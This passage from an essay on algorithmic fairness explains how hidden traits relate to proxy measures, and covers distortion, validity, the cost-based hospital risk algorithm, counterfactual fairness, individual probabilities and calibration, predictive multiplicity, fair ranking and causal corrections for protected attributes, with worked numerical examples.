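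- The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission or rejection.

In the formula w = f(v, z), a hidden trait z belongs to the construct space, and its proxy belongs to the observed space. The college wants to base its decisions on grit, but it can only apply a rule to the questionnaire.

Distortion measures how much the distances between people change from one space to another. Let d be the distance between the true traits of two people p and q, and d′ the distance between their records. The distortion is the smallest number ρ for which

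|d(p, q) − d′(p, q)| ≤ ρ

holds for every pair. If two applicants differ by 0.3 in grit and by 0.5 in their questionnaire scores, the distortion is at least 0.2, however well the questionnaire works for everyone else.

Adding 10 points to every score causes no distortion, because the distances between scores stay the same. Taking 10 points from the members of one group changes only the distances between that group and the others. Friedler and colleagues call this pattern structural bias and measure it by dividing the distortion between groups by the distortion within them.

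### Two assumptions about the hidden trait

Nobody can inspect the construct space, so a decision-maker must make assumptions about it. Friedler and colleagues name two common ones. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that records distort the traits very little, perhaps by 0.01. The second, "we're all equal", is that the trait has almost the same distribution in every group, although individuals within a group may differ a great deal.

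Suppose three applicants from the north of a country and three from the south take the same admissions test.

| Rank within region | Northern applicant's score | Southern applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 70 |
| Second | 70 | 60 |
| Third | 60 | 50 |

If what you see is what you get, the two applicants with 70 are equals, and so are the two with 60. A college with two places would then admit the northern applicant with 80 and have to choose between the two with 70. If the regions are instead equal in ability, the test has underrated the southern applicants by 10 points, and the two applicants in each row are equals. The college would then admit the best applicant from each region.

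Matching the applicants row by row also works only if the test ranks people correctly within each region. "We're all equal" does not guarantee this, since it would still hold if the southern applicant who scored 50 were the most able in the south.

*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) states both assumptions precisely. Let Y′ be the true trait, Y the record and Z the person's group.

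- What you see is what you get: Y′ = Y
- We're all equal: Y′ is independent of Z, so knowing someone's group reveals nothing about their trait

The exact version of the first assumption, Y′ = Y, also rules out tests that rank people backwards. Zero distortion alone does not, because distortion depends only on distances. A test that gave a score of 100 − x to everyone who deserved x would have no distortion.

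Each assumption supports a different measure of fairness. Yeom and Tschantz say that a model amplifies a disparity if its predictions differ more between groups than the true trait does. Statistical parity always prevents this amplification, and a perfectly accurate model will satisfy it if the groups are equal in the true trait. Equalised odds has the same two advantages if the records are accurate.

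The wrong assumption can make a model less accurate or unfair. Suppose 60 per cent of northern applicants and 40 per cent of southern applicants can really finish a degree. A model that predicts success equally often in both regions can be right about at most 90 per cent of people, averaged over the two regions. If instead the true rates are equal but the records show 60 and 40 per cent, a model that reproduces the records perfectly will satisfy equalised odds while treating southern applicants worse for no good reason.

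Yeom and Tschantz think that neither extreme is likely to be true, so they also define a range of assumptions between them. The number α, from 0 to 1, is the share of the recorded gap assumed to be real. If α is 0.25, a recorded gap of 20 percentage points reflects a true gap of 5 points, and the gap in the model's predictions may be no larger than 5 points. This limits the gap between groups, but it does not identify the individuals whose records are wrong, so it cannot be used to determine which two people are equals.

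### Why data alone cannot choose between the assumptions

The southern applicants scored 10 points lower on average. This gap could come entirely from a real difference, entirely from bias in the test, or from both, such as a real difference of 6 points and a bias of 4. Testing thousands more applicants would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it is bias. Because different causal histories can produce the same records, Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, argue that researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge.

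Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, function differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. However, researchers usually find such questions by comparing students with similar total scores, which would miss a bias that affected every question equally. The college could also check the scores against students' later grades, but its lecturers might share the test writers' bias.

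Some of the disagreement is about which trait should count. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but a college should treat them as if they did not, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that this merges a person's potential at birth with the abilities they have developed. They call the inequalities that arise between the two "life's bias".

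If southern schools taught less mathematics, the admissions test could accurately measure what applicants can do now but poorly measure what they could have learned. A hospital hiring a surgeon needs to know what applicants can do now, while a college that will teach its students for years might reasonably care more about what they could have learned. Choosing between the two is part of defining worthiness, so better tests cannot settle it.

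Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the causes of a gap between groups are not enough to decide whether statistical parity, or equal selection rates, is appropriate. They offer two counterexamples to the rule that parity should be required exactly when unjust disparities or measurement errors have caused the gap.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence or political ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social science methods to computer systems. They call the hidden trait a construct and say that a good measure of it is reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct has not changed, and valid if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

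Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that estimated teachers' effectiveness from their students' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores were unreliable.

Even a measure of income can be unreliable. The British benefits system Universal Credit counted the wages a person received over a one-month period that began when they made a claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have found the problem by checking whether the measured income depended on the day the period began.

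A measure can be reliable and still wrong, as when a ruler missing its first centimetre overstates every length by the same amount. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish seven aspects of validity.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | If income stands in for social status, chief executives rank above baristas, as expected. |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? | Income misses the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. |
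| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other good measures of the same thing? | One teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspicious. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to calculate it? | A measure of status should help to predict what people buy. |
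| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | People with lower status should have worse health on average. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools that relied on the teaching scores encouraged teachers to "teach to the test". |

Validity is a matter of degree, and a measure can do well on one aspect of validity for a bad reason. For example, two measures can agree because they share a flaw.

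### Health costs as a proxy for health need

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use algorithms to select patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The hospital wanted to choose the patients who would benefit most. The algorithm's designers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need, and they measured need by how much a patient's care would cost.

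Between 2013 and 2015, the researchers followed a main sample of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. They compared each patient's risk score with later costs and with health, which they measured using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

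Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The hospital was treating patients with the same score as equals even though the Black patients were sicker.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, but cost was a poor measure of need. Black patients in the sample cost an average of $8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for white patients. But they also had more chronic conditions, an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20, so their cost per condition was lower, at about $4,400 compared with $6,300. Black patients had more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending at a given level of health to unequal access to care. An auditor who compared only average costs might have seen nothing wrong, since the sicker group did cost more.

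To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is the change that selection by actual illness could produce, and a hospital could not achieve as much by retraining an algorithm to predict illness.

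The researchers also trained new models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the algorithm's manufacturer on national data covering about 3.7 million patients, they found that a target combining health with costs reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84 per cent.

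In *The Equity Framework*, Naggita and Aguma distinguish errors in the features a model uses from errors in the label it learns to predict. The hospital's problem was the label, which was cost. More detailed medical records would have improved the algorithm's predictions, but costs would still have understated the needs of Black patients.

Neither of the two assumptions about hidden traits fits this case, because cost misrepresented need and the groups were not equally healthy. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample, so enrolling both groups at the same rate would have reduced their share of the programme from about 18 per cent to 12. The intermediate assumptions also fail, because they allow the true gap to be at most as large as the recorded one, and here it was larger.

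This also limits what validity tests can show without outside knowledge. Jacobs and Wallach consider the 18 per cent share a warning sign because they already know that Black Americans have worse health on average. Someone who believed the groups were equally healthy might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because it counts only diagnosed conditions, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes without knowing it. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, the count understates their need, though probably by less than cost does. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who have had the tests.

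Later work has made the choice of target a routine question. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a tool that helps developers choose between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and tests it on only 1,024 patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings concern a single algorithm at one medical centre. The national data cover many more patients, which partly addresses this concern, but they come from the same algorithm.

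### Inferring knowledge from grades

Instead of relying on one proxy, a decision-maker can combine several and estimate the trait behind them. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, do this with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It recorded each student's earlier grade average (GPA), score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and average grade in the first year of law school (FYA). The researchers believe that race and sex have biased all three, so they do not treat any of them as a direct measure of what a student knows. They assume that a hidden variable K, which they call knowledge, affects them all:

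K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + a₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + a₂K + r₂R + s₂S))

FYA ~ Normal(a₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". R stands for race and S for sex, and a computer estimates the other letters from the data. The first line gives K the same bell-shaped distribution for everyone, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other lines make each result depend on K, race, sex and chance. (The Poisson distribution suits the LSAT because its scores are whole numbers.)

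The computer then infers the likely values of K from a student's results. Suppose the average GPA is 3.0 in one racial group and 2.8 in another, each unit of K adds 0.3 to a student's GPA, and chance typically moves it by 0.3. A student with 3.3 in the first group and a student with 3.1 in the second are both 0.3 above their group's average, so they get the same estimate of K. The estimate is 0.5 instead of 1 because good luck probably explains part of their success. If a second, equally informative exam also put them one unit above average, the estimate would rise to 0.67.

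Kusner and colleagues use K to predict first-year grades, so that a prediction would not change if the student had been of another race. The typical error is 0.929, against 0.873 for a model that uses all the recorded features, including race and sex. Their causal model assumes that race affects first-year grades too, so predictions from K could be less accurate even if K measured knowledge well.

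A second version of the model omits K. It uses a simple equation to estimate the average GPA and LSAT for people of each student's race and sex, subtracts those averages from the student's own scores, and predicts from the differences. The error falls to 0.918. But *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) warns that such predictions may still depend on protected attributes. For example, if scores vary by up to 20 points around the average in one group and up to 10 in another, a student 15 points above their group's average must belong to the first group.

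### What justifies the name "knowledge"

The equations define K only as something that affects all three results and is unrelated to race and sex. Knowledge of the law's prerequisites would fit this description, but so would stamina in exams or a quiet place to study.

Other researchers have interpreted the same variable differently. In *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024), K is knowledge that students can change in response to a prediction. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) infers a hidden variable by the same method and calls it "intrinsic ability". Students can acquire knowledge by studying, but presumably not intrinsic ability, and the equations give no reason to prefer either name.

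The claim that K is unrelated to race is the exact version of "we're all equal", and the data cannot confirm it. To see why, define a new variable K′ = K + cR, where c is any number. In each equation,

aK + rR = aK′ + (r − ca)R

so replacing K with K′ and adjusting the effect of race leaves every predicted grade unchanged. The two models fit the data equally well but disagree about who is equal. If R is 0 for one group and 1 for another, and c is −0.5, two students with the same K but different races are half a standard deviation apart in K′. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They write that equations of this kind are usually unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, and should count as provisional conjectures.

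The assumption that c is zero is also hard to square with calling the variable "knowledge". If some racial groups have had worse schools, their members may well know less on average when they apply, even if they had the same potential at birth. Equal distributions across groups would then make more sense for potential than for knowledge, and a law school that wanted to know which applicants were ready for its courses would need a different variable.

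A researcher could test K against something outside the equations, such as later bar exam results. If students with a higher K passed more often than others of the same race and sex, this would be evidence that K measures something useful to lawyers. But it would not show how students of different races compare, because changing c shifts K by the same amount for everyone of the same race and leaves comparisons within that race unchanged.

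## Unobservable features: predicted outcomes

A law school applicant's knowledge is hidden but already exists, whereas a loan applicant has not yet repaid or defaulted. For future events such as default, *What Is Fairness?* sets the unobservable feature z to the person's probability of the event, before any correction for protected attributes. Two applicants who want the same loan are then equal if they have the same chance of default. The bank estimates this chance with a model, and the estimate can be wrong.

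### From a person's risk to a model's estimate

Suppose Ines and Jonas each ask a bank for a loan of 8,000. Both earn 40,000 and have repaid two earlier loans, and the bank records nothing else about them. Ines's employer is about to close her office, so her true chance of default is 14 per cent. Jonas's job is secure, and his chance is 4 per cent.

| | Ines | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of default | 14% | 4% |
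| Rate among applicants with the same records | 9% | 9% |
| Closest the bank's type of formula can get | 11% | 11% |
| Estimate from the bank's actual data | 12% | 12% |

Coarsening, the step from the first row to the second, gives everyone with the same recorded features the same estimate. If half of the applicants with these records are like Ines and half are like Jonas, 9 per cent of them default, and nobody could distinguish Ines from Jonas using the bank's records.

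The third row adds approximation error. If the bank's formula lowers its predicted risk by the same amount for every extra 1,000 of income, but real risk doesn't fall so evenly, the formula will miss the true rate for some incomes however much data the bank has. The last row adds estimation error, because the bank has records of only a limited number of past borrowers. More records would reduce this error, and a more flexible formula would reduce approximation error. To reduce coarsening, the bank has to record something new, such as whether the applicant's job is secure.

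Coarsening can violate both halves of Aristotle's rule. Ines and Jonas are unequal, but the bank treats them alike. Another applicant might have the same 4 per cent chance as Jonas but receive an estimate of 3 per cent because of a higher salary, in which case the bank would treat two equals differently.

*What Is Fairness?* argues that coarsening leads to unfair treatment, but the argument assumes that different levels of worthiness always call for different treatment. This isn't true of yes-or-no decisions. If the bank accepts risks of up to 10 per cent and Ines's true risk were 8 per cent, she and Jonas should both get the loan, and it would not matter that the bank could not tell them apart.

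### How accurate an estimate has to be

A model is individually calibrated if its estimate for each person equals that person's true probability:

p̂ᵢ = pᵢ for every person i

A correct probability is sufficient for fair treatment, because the bank can combine it with the other features to get the correct worthiness, and s then gives each person the treatment they are due. It is necessary only if s is strictly monotonic, so that any change in worthiness changes the treatment. The break-even interest rate, p / (1 − p), is strictly monotonic. If the bank estimated a risk of 12 per cent for both Ines and Jonas, they would both pay 13.6 per cent interest, although the rates for their true risks are 16.3 per cent for her and 4.2 per cent for him.

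With a threshold, the estimate only has to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true value. The bank's limit for a loan of 8,000 is 10 per cent, so the bank is right to refuse Ines even though its estimate for her is two points too low. Its estimate for Jonas falls on the wrong side of the limit.

A less accurate model can therefore make fairer decisions. Imagine three applicants with true risks of 9, 9 and 30 per cent. One model estimates 11, 11 and 30, an average error of less than 1.5 points, but the bank wrongly refuses two people. Another estimates 1, 1 and 60, an average error of more than 15 points, and the bank decides all three cases correctly. Bothmann and colleagues' claim that predictive performance is a precondition of fairness is too strong here if performance means closeness to the true risk. Still, a bank rarely knows in advance which errors will put an estimate on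 the wrong side of its limit, and it may later change the limit. If it lowered the limit to 5 per cent, the second model would lead it to wrongly accept the two people with risks of 9 per cent.

*From fair predictions to just decisions* proposes a weaker condition called error fairness, which allows a model to make errors as long as they are not systematically related to any feature of the candidates, recorded or unrecorded. Coarsening violates even this condition, because the bank underestimates the risk of people whose employers are in trouble and overestimates the risk of people with secure jobs.

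Nobody can check individual calibration one person at a time. Ines will either default or repay, and both outcomes are possible whether her risk is 14 per cent or 4 per cent.

### Whether a person has a probability

A deeper objection is that there may be no true probability for an estimate to match. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50 per cent every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's chance of rain is either 0 or 100 per cent. The weather records would look the same in both worlds.

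If 10 out of 100 borrowers default, perhaps each had a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, in which case all 100 were equals. Or perhaps 10 were certain to default and 90 were certain to repay, in which case the bank had two different kinds of applicant. We cannot tell from the records of who defaulted which of these is true, so we cannot tell who was equal to whom. If everyone's future were already fixed, people would have the same probability exactly when they had the same outcome. ProPublica compared defendants in this way, grouping them by outcome.

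People often estimate the probability that an event will happen to someone from how often it happens in a group that person belongs to. But everyone belongs to many groups, and the frequency differs between them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) gives an example in which everyone has a risk score of 8, meant to indicate an 80 per cent chance of some outcome. The table shows how often the outcome occurs in eight groups of equal size.

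| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Emily is a white woman aged 20. The outcome rate is 80 per cent among white people and among people aged 20, 67.5 per cent among women, and 70 per cent among white women aged 20. Each of these figures could be called her probability of the outcome.

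Hu argues against a common defence of the COMPAS makers' measure, that equal reoffending rates across groups at each score make the score mean the same thing for everyone. In the table, the rates at a score of 8 are equal across race and age groups but not between the sexes, since the rate among men is 92.5 per cent. Only a perfect model could have equal rates for every possible group, because for any other model, someone could define a group of just the people it gets wrong.

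Using the narrowest possible group doesn't solve the problem. As Roth and colleagues point out, if an insurer considers everything it knows about a customer, it will have too few similar customers to calculate a rate. Hu adds that anyone with a general method for finding the right group could look up that group's rate and would not need calibrated scores to compare people.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that there are no true probabilities. Every probability comes from a method, meaning a choice of which facts to consider and how to turn them into a number. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data about women with the same genetic mutation. In Höltgen's view, she could call this her own risk as long as she understood that doctors had constructed it.

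On this view, the reference class problem isn't really a problem. People should choose a method calibrated on the sets of events they care about, meaning its estimates for each set add up to the number of events that occur. If a bank's estimates for 1,000 loans add up to 90 defaults, it can check them by later counting how many of those loans defaulted. Such checks are quite reliable. Höltgen calculates that if a model's estimates are 20 points too high on average across a population, they will appear to be less than 5 points too high in at most about 10 per cent of samples of 200 people and at most 0.4 per cent of samples of 500.

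This works better for the bank than for the applicant. The bank makes thousands of loans, so its errors can cancel out, while Jonas may apply only once. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer.

Höltgen's view also changes what worthiness means. Without true probabilities, individual calibration has nothing to match, and coarsening is not an error. Ines and Jonas are then equals only because the bank's method gives them the same number. A bank could therefore make unequal applicants equal by deleting a column from its records. Jonas could still object that a method that considered job security would predict defaults better, but not that the bank had got his risk wrong.

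### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if everyone agrees on the data, two models can be about equally accurate overall and give the same person very different estimates. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) looked for such pairs of models in five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records. They trained different types of model on the same data, or the same type on different people or different features. They kept a pair if the two models disagreed by more than 20 percentage points on at least 5 per cent of cases and their average squared errors differed by no more than 0.05.

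They found enough pairs for 4,517 tests, but they built the pairs to disagree, so this number doesn't show how common such disagreement is. A difference of 0.05 is also fairly large, since a model that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance would have an average squared error of only 0.25. Still, their results show that a person's estimate can depend heavily on choices that overall accuracy does little to settle.

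Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, can restrict these choices. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups listed in advance, such as women, people under 30 and people with high blood pressure. Multicalibration would have ruled out Hu's score of 8 if the list had included sex.

However, several models can pass the same test. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of women and men from the north and the south. Northern women and southern men default at a rate of 5 per cent, and southern women and northern men at a rate of 15 per cent. One model estimates a 10 per cent risk for everyone, and another gives the four groups their actual rates. Both are calibrated for women, for men, for the north and for the south, but no applicant gets the same estimate from both. Adding northern women and the other combinations to the list would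 rule out the first model, but the same problem could arise with a feature that isn't on the list. Hu therefore thinks that multicalibration makes progress only to the extent that it approaches a solution to the reference class problem.

Roth and colleagues use the disagreement itself to improve the models. Suppose that for 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 applicants, one model's estimates are all much higher than the other's, with averages of 20 and 8 per cent. The bank cannot observe anyone's probability, but it can observe that 90 of the 1,000 default, which is 9 per cent. This shows that the higher estimates are wrong on average, so the bank lowers each of them by 11 points. The model's average squared error over all applicants falls by

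0.1 × 0.11² = 0.00121

The bank then repeats this with another large group on which the models disagree. Every correction reduces one model's error, and since error cannot fall below zero, the process has to end. At that point the models agree closely about almost everyone. Roth and colleagues conclude that two models that disagree substantially cannot both be the best available. In their view, multiplicity arises because researchers usually consider only one type of model, such as decision trees of a limited size, whereas the corrections can produce a model of a different type.

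In the tests by Behzad and colleagues, the procedure took one to seven rounds, although the theory allowed for hundreds or thousands. The disagreement nearly always fell to zero. But with more than two models, the result depends on the order in which one reconciles them. On one dataset, the final model had an average squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another, so some people's estimates must have differed.

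Roth and colleagues say that their procedure can guarantee that models agree, but not that they are right. If two models use the same records, each will give Ines the same estimate as Jonas both before and after reconciliation, so the procedure does nothing about coarsening. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) criticises work of this kind for assuming a distribution in which true probabilities already exist. This assumption also fixes how much detail describes each person, which is the choice at issue in the reference class problem.

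Two reconciled models may also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is in this remaining 1 per cent. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever estimate is more favourable to him, which is practical because so few people are in his position. The second option could treat equals unequally. If the models put Kasey's risk at 8 and 14 per cent and it is really 12, he gets a loan, while someone with the same risk about whom the models agree does not.

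### Ranking people whose merit is uncertain

In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) argue that a decision-maker should account for its uncertainty about people's merit instead of relying on a single estimate. For example, an employer should state how likely each candidate is to have each level of merit, given grades, references and other evidence. If candidate A has probability p of having at least as much merit as candidate B, then A should have at least probability p of getting an outcome at least as good as B's.

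For a ranking of many candidates, they require that for every candidate x and every position k

P(x is ranked in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x is among the k best)

The number φ ranges from 0, where the employer can rank people in any way, to 1, where the ranking is completely fair.

Suppose A has a grade average of 3.9 and B has 3.8, and the employer concludes that there is a 60 per cent chance that A is better. If φ is 1, A must come first at least 60 per cent of the time and B at least 40 per cent, so the employer has to use a lottery with exactly those chances. Always putting A first would deny B the top position, which B has a 40 per cent chance of deserving. If φ is 0.5, the employer may put A first between 30 and 80 per cent of the time. For longer lists, the employer can use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a level of merit at random for each candidate, using the stated probabilities,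 and ranking people by the results.

The effect of the rule depends on whether merit is a probability or an outcome. Suppose a bank has money for one loan and two applicants, whose chances of repaying are 96 and 91 per cent. If merit is the chance of repayment, as in *What Is Fairness?*, the first applicant is certainly better and gets the loan. If merit is whether the person will actually repay, the two are probably equal, since both would repay in 87 per cent of cases. If a coin toss breaks ties, the first applicant has a 52.5 per cent chance of getting the loan and the second has a 47.5 per cent chance.

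Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a lottery between two equal candidates is fair only before the draw, because afterwards only one has the job. A lottery for a single job is also hard to verify. When the same ranking is repeated many times, chances even out and auditors can check them. In a trial at a 2020 computer science conference, half of the attendees who used a paper recommendation system got rankings that were fairer to the papers. In this trial and in tests on film ratings, much fairer rankings were almost as useful to users.

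The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, a job site can recommend only one person. It knows of a good candidate from the majority group. It also knows that one candidate from a minority group is very slightly better and that the others in that group are unqualified, but not which is which. If the minority group has 50 candidates, the fair rule gives each of them a 2 per cent chance, so the site recommends an unqualified person 98 per cent of the time. The known candidate never gets the recommendation, even though she would always come second in a full ranking, ahead of 49 of the 50. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the site now has a strong incentive to learn more about minority candidates. Until it does, though, its lack of information harms the employer and the known candidate.

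### Judging people by statistics about others

Every estimate of Ines's risk comes from what other people did, and she might object to this even if the estimate is accurate. Economists call this practice statistical discrimination, because it can disadvantage members of a group without any prejudice or false belief. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, considers employers who hesitate to promote women because women leave promising careers for family reasons more often than men. An ambitious woman who has never thought of leaving might reply that she should not be judged by her group.

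Hinsch points out that the woman belongs to many groups, defined by her education, age and professional record as well as her sex. Estimates based on too little information are unreliable and partly unfair. But even if the employer considered all her other features, her sex would still count against her as long as it helped to predict who leaves.

Hinsch doesn't think this makes the practice wrong. When people make decisions without statistics, they ask which features cause good performance, and sex isn't one of them. In statistical scoring, a feature is relevant if it improves the prediction, and people count as equal cases if they have the same predictive features. By this standard, Ines and Jonas are equal cases. If their true risks differ, the standard in *What Is Fairness?* implies that they are not equal cases. Under that standard, the ambitious woman can also make the more precise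 complaint that the employer has overestimated her own chance of leaving.

Some inferences from group statistics are both offensive and statistically careless. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) discusses a woman at a club who inferred a man's role there from the race of the club's attendants. She could have used a better reference class by checking whether he was wearing a uniform or dinner clothes. That information would have prevented her mistake, though more information would not resolve every complaint about such inferences.

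Hinsch proposes predictive value parity as the single procedural test for separating acceptable scoring from discrimination. If a bank refuses 100 women and 100 men as bad risks, and 40 of the women but only 20 of the men would have repaid, then by this test it discriminates against women. He rejects equalised odds as a rival test because nobody knows, at the time the bank decides, who would repay. Airport security likewise has to act on what it knows, even if a passenger knows that he has no bomb. This reverses Hinsch's 2023 position that the rates compared by equalised odds are an appropriate measure of fairness.

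The teacher in Loi and colleagues' example passes Hinsch's test despite giving almost no As to Buddhist students who deserve them. Hinsch also requires reasonable accuracy, so he could answer that a teacher who is wrong a third of the time fails that requirement. But the teacher would then fail for making too many errors, not for how those errors are divided between the two groups.

A bank can also fail the test even if it treats everyone according to their own risk. Suppose it knows everyone's true chance of default and refuses anyone above 10 per cent. If the women it refuses all have a 12 per cent risk and the men it refuses all have a 40 per cent risk, then 88 per cent of these women would have repaid, compared with 60 per cent of the men, so the bank fails. Hinsch could avoid this by comparing only women and men with the same score, but he would then face Hu's objection that scores can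 match by sex and still differ by age.

Hinsch argues that passing the test is not enough to make a practice just. The burden on each person must also be proportionate, and the results must fit a just distribution across society. He asks, for example, whether lenders should rely on a short list of facts about credit history when this gives young people low scores just because they have not borrowed before. Lenders could look at other evidence, such as whether applicants have paid their rent on time, which would also let them distinguish between young people whose records now look the same.

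## Correcting worthiness for the effects of protected attributes

Records of rent payments may help a bank estimate an applicant's chance of default, but even a perfect estimate can pass on the effects of discrimination. *What Is Fairness?* therefore distinguishes two kinds of unfair treatment. Treatment is descriptively unfair if it results from a wrong estimate. It is normatively unfair if it makes people bear effects of a protected attribute that society has decided not to count against them.

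Suppose Clara has a 12 per cent chance of default, but would have an 8 per cent chance if her sex had never affected her life. David has an 8 per cent chance. Both want to borrow 8,000, and the bank accepts risks of up to 10 per cent. If the bank overestimates David's risk at 11 per cent and refuses him, its treatment of him is descriptively unfair. This can happen to anyone, since no real model is individually calibrated. If the bank knows both risks exactly, lends to David and refuses Clara, its treatment of her is normatively unfair. Better data would help David but not Clara. If the bank mistakenly estimated Clara's risk at 8 per cent, it would accidentally give her the loan she is due.

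### Causal graphs and the FiND world

To decide what Clara is due, *What Is Fairness?* imagines the FiND world, in which her sex has no causal effect on whether she repays. Let Y be 1 if she repays in the real world and 0 if she defaults, and let Y_F be the same for the FiND world. Without protected attributes, worthiness depends on the first of these probabilities, and with them it depends on the second:

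π = P(Y = 1)

ψ = P(Y_F = 1)

Clara's π is 0.88 and her ψ is 0.92. David's π and ψ are both 0.92, so the two applicants are equals as measured by ψ. Not holding Clara's circumstances against her is a normative decision. Urchs and colleagues give the example of a society that decides the gender pay gap is not the individual's responsibility.

To decide which effects to remove, researchers draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects and no path along the arrows that returns to its start. For German credit records, Bothmann and colleagues draw arrows from sex and from age to loan size, savings and the risk of default. Loan size and savings also have arrows to risk, so sex has both a direct effect on risk and indirect effects through loan size and savings. Deleting the three arrows that leave sex produces the graph of the FiND world. Age keeps its arrows because it is not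 a protected attribute in this example. Bothmann and colleagues chose the graph only as an illustration and had no evidence that it was correct.

The new graph shows that sex no longer affects savings, but not how much anyone would have saved. Women might have as much as men do now, or men might have as little as women do now. The graph also doesn't specify which woman would have which amount.

### Moving each person to the same rank in another group

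Rank-preserving warping supplies these amounts by moving a woman from her rank among women to the same rank among men. If x is a woman's recorded value and x̃ is her warped value, then

P(X ≤ x̃ | man, same age) = P(X ≤ x | woman, same age)

so a woman who has saved more than 80 per cent of women her age gets the savings of a man who has saved more than 80 per cent of men that age. Few datasets contain enough people of each age to calculate this directly. Bothmann and colleagues instead use residuals, the differences between people's actual values and a model's predictions. If Clara is 40 and has savings of 7,500, the steps could look like this:

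1. One model predicts women's savings from their age, and another predicts men's. For a 40-year-old, they predict 6,000 and 10,000.
2. Clara's residual is 7,500 − 6,000 = 1,500.
3. Of all the women in the data, 80 per cent have a residual of 1,500 or less.
4. Of all the men, 80 per cent have a residual of 3,000 or less.
5. Clara's warped savings are 10,000 + 3,000 = 13,000.

The bank does the same for the size of the loan and, in the records of past borrowers, for whether each woman repaid, which can turn a recorded default into a repayment. It leaves men's data unchanged. The bank then trains an ordinary model on the warped data, without sex as an input. When another woman applies, it warps her features before entering them into the model.

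Using residuals greatly reduces the amount of data needed, but it can produce inaccurate ranks. Savings probably vary more among older people, so a residual of 1,500 might be exceptional at 25 and ordinary at 60. The method would still give a 25-year-old woman and a 60-year-old woman with that residual the same rank.

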